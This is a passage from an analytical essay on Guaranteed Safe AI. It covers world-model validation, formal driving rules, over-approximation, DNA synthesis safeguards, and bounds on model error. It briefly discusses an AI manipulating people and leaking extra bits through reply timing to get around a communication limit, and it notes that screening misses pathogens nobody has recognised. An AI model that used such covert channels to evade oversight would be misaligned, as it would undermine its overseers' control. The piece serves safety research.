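They found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. A program that receives one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. This exception doesn't help with a world model, because nobody can make storms or financial crises arrive faster, and simulated ones come from the model under test.

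Later specialists reached similar conclusions. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

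These figures are a large part of the case for proofs. If no feasible amount of testing can establish a rate of one in a billion, proof looks like the only way to establish it. But the proof rests on assumptions about the world, and an operator who supports those assumptions only by counting uneventful hours would have to count for the same 340,000 years.

Theory can support an assumption as well as counting can. Paulson points out that people expect the sun to rise tomorrow because they have a detailed theory of the solar system that also predicts eclipses, not merely because it has always risen. Similarly, an engineer can calculate the most that a pipe of a given width can carry at a given pressure. Her calculation relies on centuries of experiments on flowing water, so she doesn't need to watch this particular pipe for very long. The more closely an assumption is tied to well-tested theory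 or to something that people built and can measure, the less it depends on its own track record. An assumption about how traders will respond to a new kind of AI has neither kind of support.

### The risk that the argument is wrong

Theory brings its own risk, because somebody may have applied the wrong theory or left something out. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out a way to account for this. They were concerned with arguments that give a tiny probability to a catastrophe, such as the claim that a particle collider will not destroy the Earth. The calculated probability applies only if the argument is sound, so the total risk has two parts:

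P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm if sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm if flawed)

Suppose a verifier proves that the risk is at most one in a billion in the world model. There is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and if it has one, there is a 1% chance of harm. The total is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁴,

or one in 10,000. That is 100,000 times the figure in the proof, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Varying the numbers shows what would help:

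| Change to the example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| The proof gives one in a trillion instead of one in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| The chance of a serious flaw falls from 1% to 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| A planner tends to choose plans that exploit the flaw, so harm follows half the time | 1 in 200 |

Improving the model reduces the risk proportionally here, while strengthening the proof has no visible effect. Judging by the last row, the same world model may be good enough for a cautious controller but not for an AI that searches through thousands of plans.

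If a serious flaw still led to harm 1% of the time, the chance of such a flaw would have to be around one in ten million for the total chance of harm to be close to one in a billion. It is hard to see how anybody could justify such confidence in a model of an open environment, when the designers of Castle Bravo failed to bound the yield of a single device.

The proof is still useful under this calculation. If the AI would cause harm with a probability of 1% without any safeguard, the proof has reduced the risk a hundredfold. But the figure from the proof cannot be quoted as the risk in the world. Both values of 1% are only illustrations. Some researchers hope to bound the chance of error at each step of an AI's operation, which would replace such guesses with justified numbers.

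### A proof about careful driving

The most instructive argument about validation in the GS AI debate concerns self-driving cars. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front, in case it brakes as hard as it can. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The car behind takes one second to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the car in front brakes at 8. Leaving out any acceleration during the response, the calculation is:

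1. The car behind covers 20 metres before it starts to brake.
2. It then needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop.
3. The car in front needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.
4. The gap must therefore be at least 20 + 50 − 25 = 45 metres.

RSS combines rules like this one with rules about changing lanes, right of way and poor visibility. The proof shows that, inside the model, a car that obeys these rules will not cause a collision.

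The researcher David Manheim used RSS to argue that proofs can be useful in messy physical settings. He proposed a car with a verified operating-system kernel, sensors with known failure rates, and a simple, provable program to block any command from the neural network that broke the RSS rules. He wrote at first that if the cars on the road followed the rules, they would *have* accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

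A critic called this plainly false. The road may be more slippery than the car estimates. If ice halves the braking of both cars in the example, the necessary gap grows from 45 to 70 metres. The car may also misread the layout of the road, or an obstruction may force it off the road. The critic also complained that the rules ignored pedestrians, though he later granted that the RSS paper does discuss them, in his view only cursorily. He thought the proof concerned a toy world, and that the only question that mattered was whether it carried over to real streets.

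Manheim replied that the paper requires a car to drive so that, after its reaction time, it can stop at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian. But he agreed that the car may hit somebody who jumps out from behind an obstacle, and he changed "have" to "cause". He also added exceptions, including pedestrians who leap into the road, other people's illegal acts, lightning and meteors. He regards slippery roads as an ordinary engineering problem, with the braking figure as an uncertain input to the proof.

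The new verb changes the specification from "no collision" to "no collision that is this car's fault". Another participant doubted that anyone could define fault precisely enough. If a car slides on ice, for example, the city could have salted the road earlier, and the car could have driven more slowly. Manheim defends the second specification on the grounds that no car can prevent every harm others might cause. Only an AI that controlled everything could guarantee that, and few people would call such an AI safe.

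His answer is reasonable for traffic, where a single crash does limited damage, and courts and insurers deal with whatever the rules leave out. It is less reassuring for an AI whose worst mistake could be irreversible, because people would then want a guarantee about the outcome rather than an assurance that somebody else was to blame.

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich raised a more general objection, that safety in an open world cannot be proved. A car must recognise when it meets something unlike anything in its training, such as a new kind of scooter or an unexpected kangaroo, so that it can act cautiously. Methods for doing this depend on an internal representation in which unfamiliar things look different from familiar ones, and Dietterich believes no one can guarantee that this will hold for things nobody has seen. Proving the car safe would require it to have a perfect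 measure of what it does not know.

Manheim agreed with the general claim but denied that it affects the narrow task of building cars that do not cause accidents. Both can be right, because Dietterich's argument rules out a proof that a car will be safe whatever it meets, but not a proof that it will be safe if its sensors classify everything around it correctly. But people who ride in the car need some reason to believe that the sensors will do this, and kangaroos and new scooters make that doubtful.

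Dietterich then suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from". Researchers would state all their assumptions and measure progress by how far they could reduce them. Manheim liked the idea enough to add the phrase to his essay's title.

### What explicit assumptions gain

A written list of assumptions breaks the question of whether a car is safe into narrower questions that different people can answer. Tyre engineers can measure braking on wet roads, and sensor makers can measure how often a camera misses a cyclist. After an accident, investigators can ask which assumption failed, but a neural network that was merely trained on good driving has no such list for them to check.

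The weakness is in assumptions that nobody wrote down. Manheim added the exceptions for pedestrians, illegal acts and meteors to his essay only after critics objected, so his list probably has further gaps. Smith illustrated the difficulty with a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer may specify the temperature, volume, power consumption and price. She also expects the refrigerator not to fling out projectiles when she opens the door, but she would never think to write that down.

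It is always possible to add a final assumption that nothing else relevant happens. For the tank, it would read "no water enters except through the pipe". This single short assumption makes the theorem true whatever the builder does, so Dietterich's measure of progress can't simply count assumptions. The useful measure is how well people can check each one. A tank's operators can make the assumption quite credible by inspecting the walls, putting on a lid and locking the room, but nobody can isolate an economy in this way.

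As of 2026, researchers working on learned world models do not yet list assumptions. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes prediction from assurance, which means building justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in the conditions of its use. For example, a car approved for certain levels of visibility must detect when visibility falls below them and assess what that means for safety. Most current world models predict likely futures well, but their designers usually leave operating limits, error bounds and safety constraints outside the model.

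Zou also warns that a model may learn that fog and collisions occur together without being able to predict what would happen if visibility alone dropped. Assurance requires this kind of causal prediction. Separate models often support a car's planning, simulated tests and safety case, so they may embody different ideas of acceptable risk.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. It describes a robot whose internal state loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may be too close to stop by the time the obstacle reappears.

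Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how such models compress what they observe. Many keep only the information that helps with the task, so they may not distinguish between two situations with the same expected reward, even though an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other. Models that generate video are easier to inspect, but their output may look realistic even when the underlying physics is wrong. An auditor of the tank can read "at most 4" in the equations and check the pipe, but a learned model's corresponding assumptions are spread over its parameters, and nobody has yet written them out as statements an auditor could check.

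## What does a deliberately cautious model guarantee, and at what price?

A model that claims less is easier to justify. An engineer who cannot show that the tank's inflow never exceeds 4 units an hour may still be able to show that it never exceeds 8, because the pipe is too narrow to carry more. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on this in its main answer to the critics, since a guarantee needs an accurate model but not an exact one.

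In formal methods, a model is sound if everything it implies about the system is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. Ammann wants soundness and is willing to give up completeness. She has in mind sound over-approximations, which are models that allow every behaviour the real system can show, and usually more. If no behaviour in the model violates the specification, no real behaviour does either. But the model may contain a violation that could never happen in reality, and the verifier will then reject a harmless action.

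This also answers part of Dickson's complaint that nobody can collect complete data about the present state of the world. If the operator knows only that the tank's level is between 40 and 60, the verifier can start from that whole range. With the valve open and an inflow of at most 4, the level never exceeds 60 from any starting level in that range.

### The condition on abstractions

Dalrymple and colleagues state in a footnote when a simplified model counts as a sound abstraction of a detailed one. The condition has four ingredients:

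- *f* is the rule by which the real state changes.
- *A* is the set of simpler states that the model uses.
- *a* links each real state to the simpler states that describe it.
- *g* is the rule by which the simpler states change.

The condition is f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g, with each side read from left to right. If the real system takes a step and we then describe the result in the model's terms, that description must be among the outcomes we get by describing the system first and then letting the model take a step.

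Both rules in the footnote give probabilities for the next state, but a version of the tank without them is enough to show the idea. In this version, the model records only which 10-unit band the level is in.

1. The real level is 50.3 and the valve is open. In one hour 2.7 units flow in and 5 drain out, which leaves 48.0. The description of this result is "40 to 50".
2. Now describe first. A level of 50.3 is in the band "50 to 60". From anywhere in that band the level falls by between 1 and 5 units in an hour, so the model has to allow both "50 to 60" and "40 to 50" as the next state.
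3. The real result is one of the two. The condition holds if this is true for every level and every inflow, not just for these.

A model can meet the condition and still be more cautious than it needs to be. With the valve shut, a level in the band "50 to 60" can climb into the next band within an hour, so the model has to allow a climb of one band every hour. The modeled level can therefore reach 100 in the fifth hour, and the model guarantees only four hours of safety, while the original model guarantees 12.5 hours from a level of 50. Grouping levels into bands discards the fact that water flowing in at 4 units an hour takes two and a half hours to cross a band.

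Checking the condition by calculation also requires writing down *f*. The engineers can do that for the tank, but nobody can do it for an economy. A modeller of an economy therefore has to argue from evidence that the model allows everything that could happen, which raises the problems of validation again.

Ammann's example of a good abstraction does not meet the condition. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, where the hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat meeting the ball. Adding three springs to the simulated bat made the simulation good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber. The robot is evidence that a model can leave out a lot of detail and still be useful, which is a weaker claim than that the model is sound.

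### Sets in place of a single probability

Engineers who are unsure about the inflow might express their doubt as a probability, assuming that every value from 0 to 8 is equally likely and that each hour is independent of the last. The average inflow would then be 4, less than the 5 that drain away, and the calculated chance of an overflow within a week would be far below one in a million. But if the builder's second pipe brings the total to a steady 7, the tank overflows after 25 hours. The error comes from assuming, without evidence, that high and low hours balance out.

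Uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, when no single probability can be justified. GS AI handles it with nondeterminism, which in computer science means that a model lists possible outcomes without giving their probabilities. A nondeterministic model of the tank allows any inflow from 0 to 8 in any hour, for any reason. It covers both a steady inflow of 7 and the float switch that opened a second pipe only after the level had dropped to 45.

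Modellers can combine the two approaches when they know something about the probabilities but not enough to choose one. Suppose a storm would flood the room and cause £10,000 of damage, and the engineers know only that the chance of a storm in any hour is between 0.1% and 1%. The world model then returns a set of probability distributions. Over ten hours, the chance of a storm is between about 1% and 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), so the expected damage is between about £100 and £960. A cautious verifier uses the worst-case expectation, £960. This upper bound still holds if the chance of a storm changes from hour to hour, as long as it never exceeds 1%, whatever has happened before. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Ammann mentions, also works with such sets of distributions.

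Dalrymple and colleagues want to treat people the same way. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand, and point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead that the model include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them.

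This works well when physical limits restrict what a person can do. If a cleaner can add up to 1 unit of water an hour with a hose, the total inflow is at most 5, and the open valve can still drain it. The proof doesn't depend on why she picks up the hose. If she can also shut the valve, the guarantee shrinks to 10 hours.

Over-approximation works badly when the danger lies in what an AI might persuade people to do. Ammann says GS AI is meant for systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology, and a commenter asked her how anyone could over-approximate that. A model in which people might do anything after reading a message is sound, but no message would count as safe under it.

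Another commenter sketched an answer based on her proposal for limiting what an AI can communicate. If the verifier proves that a solution is correct and that it is the only one, the AI can only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If there are 1,000 acceptable solutions, the AI's choice among them conveys about ten bits. Her over-approximation is to assume that people are safe from any manipulation that takes fewer than N bits, for some number N.

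The same commenter noted that nobody knows a safe value for N, and that an AI could leak extra bits through the time it takes to reply. Even twenty yes-or-no answers allow about a million different messages. N plays the same role as the limit on the tank's inflow, but unlike with that limit, no one can measure what a safe value would be. The first commenter also asked how much economically valuable work consists of tasks with a provably unique answer, which is a fair question for any scheme of this kind.

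### The tank with a wider margin

If the engineers raise the assumed limit on the inflow from 4 to 8, the level can rise by 8 − 5 = 3 units an hour even with the valve open. The 50 units of free space then last at least 16 hours and 40 minutes. The second pipe no longer breaks the proof, because the actual inflow of 7 is within the limit, and the tank overflows after 25 hours, well after the guarantee has ended. The old guarantee had no time limit, but it was false in the real world.

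The table shows the effect of other limits, starting from a level of 50.

| Assumed limit on inflow | Guaranteed time, valve open | Guaranteed time, valve shut | Allows for the second pipe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unlimited | 12 h 30 min | No |
| 5 | Unlimited | 10 h | No |
| 6 | 50 h | 8 h 20 min | No |
| 8 | 16 h 40 min | 6 h 15 min | Yes |
| 20 | 3 h 20 min | 2 h 30 min | Yes |
| None | None | None | Yes, but proves nothing |

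A model that puts no limit on inflow gives a vacuous guarantee, which is true but useless because the model is so cautious that it permits almost no action. Guarantees can be vacuous to different degrees. With a limit of 20, the verifier still permits some actions, but they are of no use to an operator who wants to leave the tank alone overnight.

The owner can also accommodate a more cautious model by buying equipment. With a limit of 8, the override that opens the valve whenever the level is above 90 no longer gives a permanent guarantee, because the level can keep rising while the valve is open. A larger valve that drains 8 units an hour restores the guarantee. From 90 or below, the level can reach at most 98 within an hour, and above 90 the open valve stops any further rise, so "the level is at most 98" is an inductive invariant. The owner can use the cautious model to work out what size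 of valve to buy, and the AI loses very little freedom.

The arithmetic does not show that 8 is the right limit. The engineers did not know about the second pipe, and if they had multiplied their limit by 1.5 instead of 2, the proof would have failed. The designers of Castle Bravo also allowed for uncertainty, but their range was too narrow.

### Which omitted causes caution absorbs

The widened model protects against some surprises that nobody had thought of and is useless against others:

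| Unforeseen event | Its effect in the model's terms | Does the widened model allow for it? |
|---|---|---|
| A second pipe adds 3 units an hour | Inflow of up to 7 | Yes |
| A float switch opens that pipe when the level drops | Inflow of up to 7 that depends on the level | Yes |
| A burst main adds 10 units an hour | Inflow of up to 14 | No, the inflow is out of range |
| Leaves block the valve | Drainage below 5 | No, the model treats drainage as fixed |
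| The second pipe carries sewage | None | No, the model has no variable for water quality |

A cautious model still accounts for the effects of an omitted cause if the cause acts through a variable already in the model and the effects stay within the range allowed for that variable. The modeller needs to know which quantities matter and how far anything could move them, but not what the cause is.

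This partly answers the objection from unknown unknowns. The engineers can also widen the range for drainage and add a term for any other gain or loss of water. But sewage can make the tank poisonous while every number in the model stays within its range. The method can't address this unless someone thinks of water quality. She can then add a variable for it and allow it any value from clean to foul. That makes the model sound on this point, but nobody can use it to prove that the water is fit to drink until she finds evidence for a tighter limit.

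Control engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. An aircraft's controller relies on a simplified model that leaves out effects such as wing bending or short delays in the electronics. Engineers call these effects unmodelled dynamics. In 1978 John Doyle showed that a popular method for designing optimal controllers guaranteed no tolerance for errors in the model. Even a tiny error could make some controlled systems unstable.

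Robust control, the field that grew out of such findings, adds an unknown component to the model, usually written Δ. Engineers assume only that Δ is stable and that its effect has a limited size. A component's gain is the most it can amplify a signal. By the small-gain theorem, a result from the 1960s, if two stable components feed into each other, the loop is stable whenever the product of their gains is below 1. So if Δ can double a signal, the rest of the loop has to keep its gain below one half. The proof covers bending wings, slow electronics and any other stable effect within the size limit, whether or not anyone has identified it. The resulting controller is usually more sluggish, because it has to respond weakly to rapid changes, where the simplified model tends to be least accurate.

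This is the best precedent that proponents of GS AI have, since people fly in aircraft designed this way. But it has the same limitation as the tank. Engineers get the limit on Δ from theory and measurement, for instance by shaking a structure at many frequencies and recording how it responds. Δ acts on forces and positions that the model already contains, so a proof that a wing will not flutter doesn't cover ice in the fuel.

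### How caution turns into vacuity

Even a model with sensible limits can produce a useless guarantee, because caution accumulates during the calculation. Steve Omohundro gave a small example in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, a post that proposes projects for this kind of research. Interval arithmetic bounds a result with little computation by replacing each number with a range. If x is somewhere between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. But interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated, so it has to allow for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0 and returns the range from −1 to 1.

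The same thing can happen with two connected water tanks that start with 50 units each, if up to 4 units an hour can flow from the first to the second. The total is always 100. A verifier that tracks each tank separately calculates that after ten hours the first holds between 10 and 50 units and the second between 50 and 90, which puts the total between 60 and 140. All three ranges are sound, but the last is far too wide because the calculation ignores the fact that any water missing from the first tank is in the second.

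A critic in that discussion warned that for a large language model, such ranges would grow too wide to be informative. Omohundro replied that better methods track how variables depend on one another, or split the ranges into smaller pieces. If we cut the range of x into ten equal parts, the answer narrows to between −0.1 and 0.1. But with ten variables, each cut into ten parts, there are ten billion combinations to check. Splitting the ranges therefore tightens the bounds but takes more computing time, and the critic doubted that anyone could get much better bounds without that time growing out of control.

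Omohundro's preferred solution is to leave the large network alone and require the AI to submit a simple program or control policy with a proof that it is safe. If the AI can't do that, it isn't allowed to act in a dangerous setting. The critic thought that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would make systems hopelessly uncompetitive. The tank's override suggests that the loss can be small where a simple safeguard exists. For tasks that need the large network's full ability, the critic has the stronger case.

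Caution in the specification also limits what an AI can do. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for safety, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Such an AI would be safe in many respects, but it is hard to see how it could run a power grid.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds challenged proponents of guaranteed-safe AI to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for work on spreading engineered genes through wild populations. A rule that refuses all experiments with engineered organisms is easy to verify, and so is one that allows everything. A rule between the two requires a judgement about which experiments are dangerous, and biologists disagree about that.

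### The dispute over DNA synthesis

The longest argument about cautious models concerns machines that make DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. They also suggest a narrower option of building machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

Dickson objects to the broader proposal, arguing that precisely predicting how a new virus will affect a person requires simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of 2 billion atoms, choosing an especially simple cell to make this possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if human cells were as simple, simulating all of them for one year would take roughly a billion billion times as much computation,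 not counting the interactions between cells.

His figures show that nobody will simulate a whole body soon. But like his figures on brain mapping, they count against a guarantee only if the guarantee needs a precise prediction. Even a whole-body simulation would not be enough, because it would cover only one body in one condition. Any conclusion about people in general would still have to allow for a range of bodies, which already means over-approximating.

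In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that biologists don't know enough to prove DNA safe for humans. He says such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", as well as quantum chemistry. By his account, about 40% of human RNA is unexplained, and some recently discovered RNA assembles itself into rectangles in the gut for reasons nobody understands.

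A cautious test is still possible despite this kind of ignorance, because it can treat whatever nobody understands as possibly dangerous. But if any sequence might interact with the unexplained part of biology in any way, the test has to refuse every sequence. His objection is therefore that a sound test of general harmlessness would be vacuous, and he is probably right about general harmlessness.

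Ammann proposes testing only whether a virus can enter human cells. Each simulation would pair one protein that the virus codes for with one protein on the surface of human cells, on a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no viral protein can bring about entry, the virus cannot infect anyone. For a virus with 10 proteins and human cells that display around 3,000, this would mean running around 30,000 small simulations instead of simulating 36 trillion cells.

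The idea is good, but the test as she describes it may not be sound. HIV normally enters a cell by attaching to two different human proteins in turn. If the designers test one human protein at a time, they could find that neither is enough for entry and approve the virus. They could instead refuse anything that attaches to any surface protein, which would exclude HIV but also much else. Or they could test every pair of human proteins, which would raise the number of simulations from 30,000 to about 450 million. They would also need a complete list of surface proteins, including variants that only some people carry, and binding predictions that err only by overstating the danger.

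Ammann says her test would also forbid some helpful gene therapies, many of which use modified viruses because viruses are good at entering cells. She therefore adds a second stage. Laboratories would look for an antibody against each dangerous protein and refuse to make a sequence only if they found none. They would then monitor the environment for the sequences they allowed. This permits more, but it replaces the guarantee that a virus cannot infect anyone with an expectation that a treatment will be ready if it does. That expectation depends on factories, hospitals and the virus not changing. Ammann concedes that the whole system is beyond current capabilities.

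The entry test also misses harms that do not involve a virus entering a human cell. A sequence may code for a toxin that bacteria can produce, or for a virus that kills crops. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells. A virus that cannot enter human cells today may also mutate and gain that ability later. A cautious model of cell entry has no variables for any of these possibilities, just as the tank model has none for sewage.

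Omohundro says that he and Tegmark assumed a list of approved DNA sequences, drawn up for example by a biosafety board, and never proposed an automatic judge of which DNA is safe. The DNA synthesis machine would make only what is on the list, and the proof would show that no AI could get it to make anything else. In his reply to Dickson, he added that an authority could sign approved sequences cryptographically, and that the machine should erase its own keys if anyone tampers with it.

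This avoids nearly all the biology. The claim about the machine concerns hardware and software that people design, so engineers have a realistic chance of proving it, though they would also have to model physical tampering. However, his reply doesn't fully describe what proponents want. The position paper he co-wrote includes the AI that judges any given sequence, and Dickson was responding to that.

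An approved list forbids every new sequence until the board has examined it. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible strands of only 100 bases. Almost all of them are useless, but a researcher's next idea is unlikely to be on the list already. The list also leaves the board to judge biological safety, and its members can make mistakes. They would have to consider combinations too, since scientists have built an infectious horsepox virus from synthetic fragments. If each fragment of a dangerous genome looks harmless, a board that examines them one at a time might approve them all. The guarantee also covers only machines built this way.

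Existing policy has mostly taken the opposite approach. According to *Is that DNA dangerous*, an American advisory board recommended in 2006 that federally funded researchers buy DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. These companies make anything their screening does not flag. Screening interferes much less with research, and a proof that a machine never makes the smallpox genome would be valuable. But neither protects against a pathogen that nobody has recognised as dangerous, and an AI capable of designing new pathogens would look for such gaps.

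A list of approved sequences gives the strongest protection but stops the most research, while screening for known dangers gives the weakest protection and stops the least. Ammann's entry test could fall between them if someone can build a version that is both sound and practical.

### What would answer Hatfield-Dodds

Hatfield-Dodds told Ammann that he did not have time for a detailed response, but called the central claim, that sound and non-vacuous over-approximations are feasible, "risible". He also described GS AI as vaporware, and said that he would like to see a demonstration project and that papers and posts would not persuade him. Another commenter thought "vaporware" unfair, since the position paper was less than a year old and ARIA was funding work that would test it.

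His statement is too strong as a claim about every physical system. Robust control provides useful over-approximations of machines, and the tank has one too. But nobody has yet produced a counterexample among the systems for which people want GS AI. Ammann's table-tennis robot has no certified bound, and her entry test has only been proposed.

Progress in verifying software would not show that a model of a cell or a power grid allows everything the real one can do. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year, and that AI can produce verified code in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny and 27% in Lean. These gains are impressive, but they concern only proofs about programs.

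A convincing demonstration would need a physical system, limits that the designers state in advance, outsiders with a reason to break them, and a measure of usefulness. For DNA screening, a referee could hide 300 dangerous sequences among thousands of ordinary research orders. If even one got through, the claim of soundness would be refuted, and the share of ordinary orders refused would show how close the guarantee was to being vacuous. Catching all 300 would not prove soundness. By the rule for failure-free records, it would show only that the miss rate is probably below 1% for sequences like those in the test. But together with a model that biologists could inspect, that result would be far better evidence than anyone has today.

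In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would produce a simpler demonstration, a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it cannot be picked. The proof and at least three working copies must exist by the end of 2026, the design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and experts who know the design must have tried and failed to pick the lock by the end of 2027.

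A lock is about as closed as a physical system can be, yet the participants immediately had trouble deciding what the model of the attacker should include. One asked whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts, would count as a pick. The proof may miss the best attack if the model leaves such devices out. But a model that includes every object that fits the keyhole also includes the right key, so no lock that opens could be proven secure.

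The position paper's co-author who took the other side of the bet later put his chance of winning below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project on physical systems to start within six months, and none did. If he loses because nobody made a serious attempt, the result will be little evidence about whether such a lock is possible.

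## Can the chance that the model is wrong be bounded?

Even a cautious model can be wrong, so Dalrymple and colleagues want the strength of a guarantee to depend on how reliable its model is. According to a footnote in their paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

### Deriving the bound

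Suppose the model lists every outcome it allows at the next step. An error is a step at which something happens that isn't on the list, such as 7 units of water flowing into a tank when the model allows at most 4.

1. The first step is free of errors with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. If it is, the second step is also free of errors with probability at least 1 − ε, so the chance that both are is at least (1 − ε)².
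3. Continuing in this way, the chance that all n steps are free of errors is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
4. The model allows every error-free history, and the proof covers every history that the model allows. The policy is therefore safe with at least this probability.

The errors don't have to be independent, but ε must bound the chance of an error after *every* error-free history the policy can produce, including rare ones. An average over typical histories is not enough.

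| Chance of an error per step (ε) | Guaranteed over 1,000 steps | Guaranteed over a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically nothing |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

An AI that sets the tank's valve once an hour takes 114 years to reach a million steps, while one that acts ten times a second takes 28 hours.

These percentages are lower limits, and the real chance of safety may be much higher, partly because many errors do no harm. The formula also treats each step as a new risk, but some flaws are either present from the start or never present. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the builder connected his second pipe before the tank came into use, and that this would cause an error in the first hour. If no other errors are possible, the chance of an error-free run is 99% however long the tank operates, but with ε = 1% the formula's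 lower limit is close to zero after 1,000 hours.

### Where ε could come from

The obvious way to estimate ε is to compare the model with the world many times and count the errors. The count includes errors from every cause, even those nobody has thought of, which helps when the worry is an omitted cause. By the rule for failure-free records, bounding ε at about one in a million requires three million steps without an error, or 342 years of hourly readings of the tank.

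The count also applies only to the conditions it was made under, and a planner can change those conditions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a delivery robot that has learned its way around a warehouse, mostly by driving along the main corridor. It then finds a rarely used shortcut that looks very advantageous. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it.

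Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the recorded trips used the shortcut, and that the model was wrong on 1 in 100 of those and right on all the others. The measured error rate is one in a million, which is accurate for the recorded trips and would guarantee 1,000 safe trips with a probability of 99.9%. If the robot now takes the shortcut every time, the same model has an error rate of 1 in 100, and the guaranteed probability of 1,000 safe trips falls to about 1 in 23,000.

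So for ε to stay valid when a planner is used, it has to hold for whatever the planner might choose to do, including things nobody has tried. The same paper reports that current estimates of a learned model's error often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment. It proposes updating the estimates as the agent learns, and having the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough evidence.

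It also points to safe policy improvement, a method that keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. This works for small problems but needs a lot of data. Dalrymple and colleagues also favour keeping many models, because a single learned model is often confident and wrong in new situations. Two theorems show what keeping many models can guarantee.

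### An agent that expects the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that avoids new kinds of disaster without anybody having to describe them. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a list of world models, which may be infinitely long, and gives each one a positive weight. After every observation it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so that models that predicted the observation gain weight.
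2. It takes the heaviest models, in order, until they hold more than a fraction β of the total weight, such as 95%.
3. It looks for the policy whose expected reward is highest in the *worst* of these models.
4. It may let a mentor act instead. The mentor is a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent defers if the worst-case value of every policy is zero, or if a randomly drawn guess about the world and the mentor suggests that the mentor would do sufficiently better.

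In the long run this agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the chance that it defers falls towards zero. The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one to make E happen for the first time.

The proof uses a pessimistic copy of the true world model that is identical to it until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. Before E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can distinguish them. If the copy stays among the models with the most weight, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or, if every plan is worth zero, defers to the mentor.

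It remains to show that the twin stays on the shortlist. Let w be the current weight of the truth.

1. After an observation z, Bayes' rule multiplies w by the probability that the truth gave to z, divided by the average probability that all the models gave to z.
2. The reciprocal, 1/w, is therefore multiplied by the average probability divided by the true one.
3. Averaged over the observations that the truth actually produces, this factor is at most 1, because the true probabilities cancel and the average ones add up to no more than 1. So 1/w does not rise on average.
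4. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average reaches c times its starting value with a probability of at most 1/c. The weight of the truth therefore ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value, for example, with a probability of at most 1%.

The twin's weight is a constant fraction of the truth's until E happens, so the same limit applies to it. The chance that the agent causes E is therefore at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's starting weight.

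This agent could have coped with the float switch that opens a second pipe once the tank's level drops to 45. Suppose 4 units an hour flow in steadily and nobody has ever opened the valve at a level of 46 or below. Let E be the event that someone does. The agent only has to consider it possible that something terrible follows E, and it will then shut the valve or ask, even if it has no model of float switches or pipes.

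If the twin starts with a weight of one in a billion, the formula requires 1 − β to be one in a hundred billion to limit the risk to 1%. The agent must then consider almost every model available to it. Cohen and Hutter answer that a long period under the mentor's control would first raise the true model's weight. But all the weights add up to 1, so for any fixed β only finitely many twins can have enough weight, and the twin for a catastrophe that takes a long description to define will probably not be among them. The designers don't have to describe a catastrophe to use this method, but unless they do, they cannot tell whether their β is high enough to cover it.

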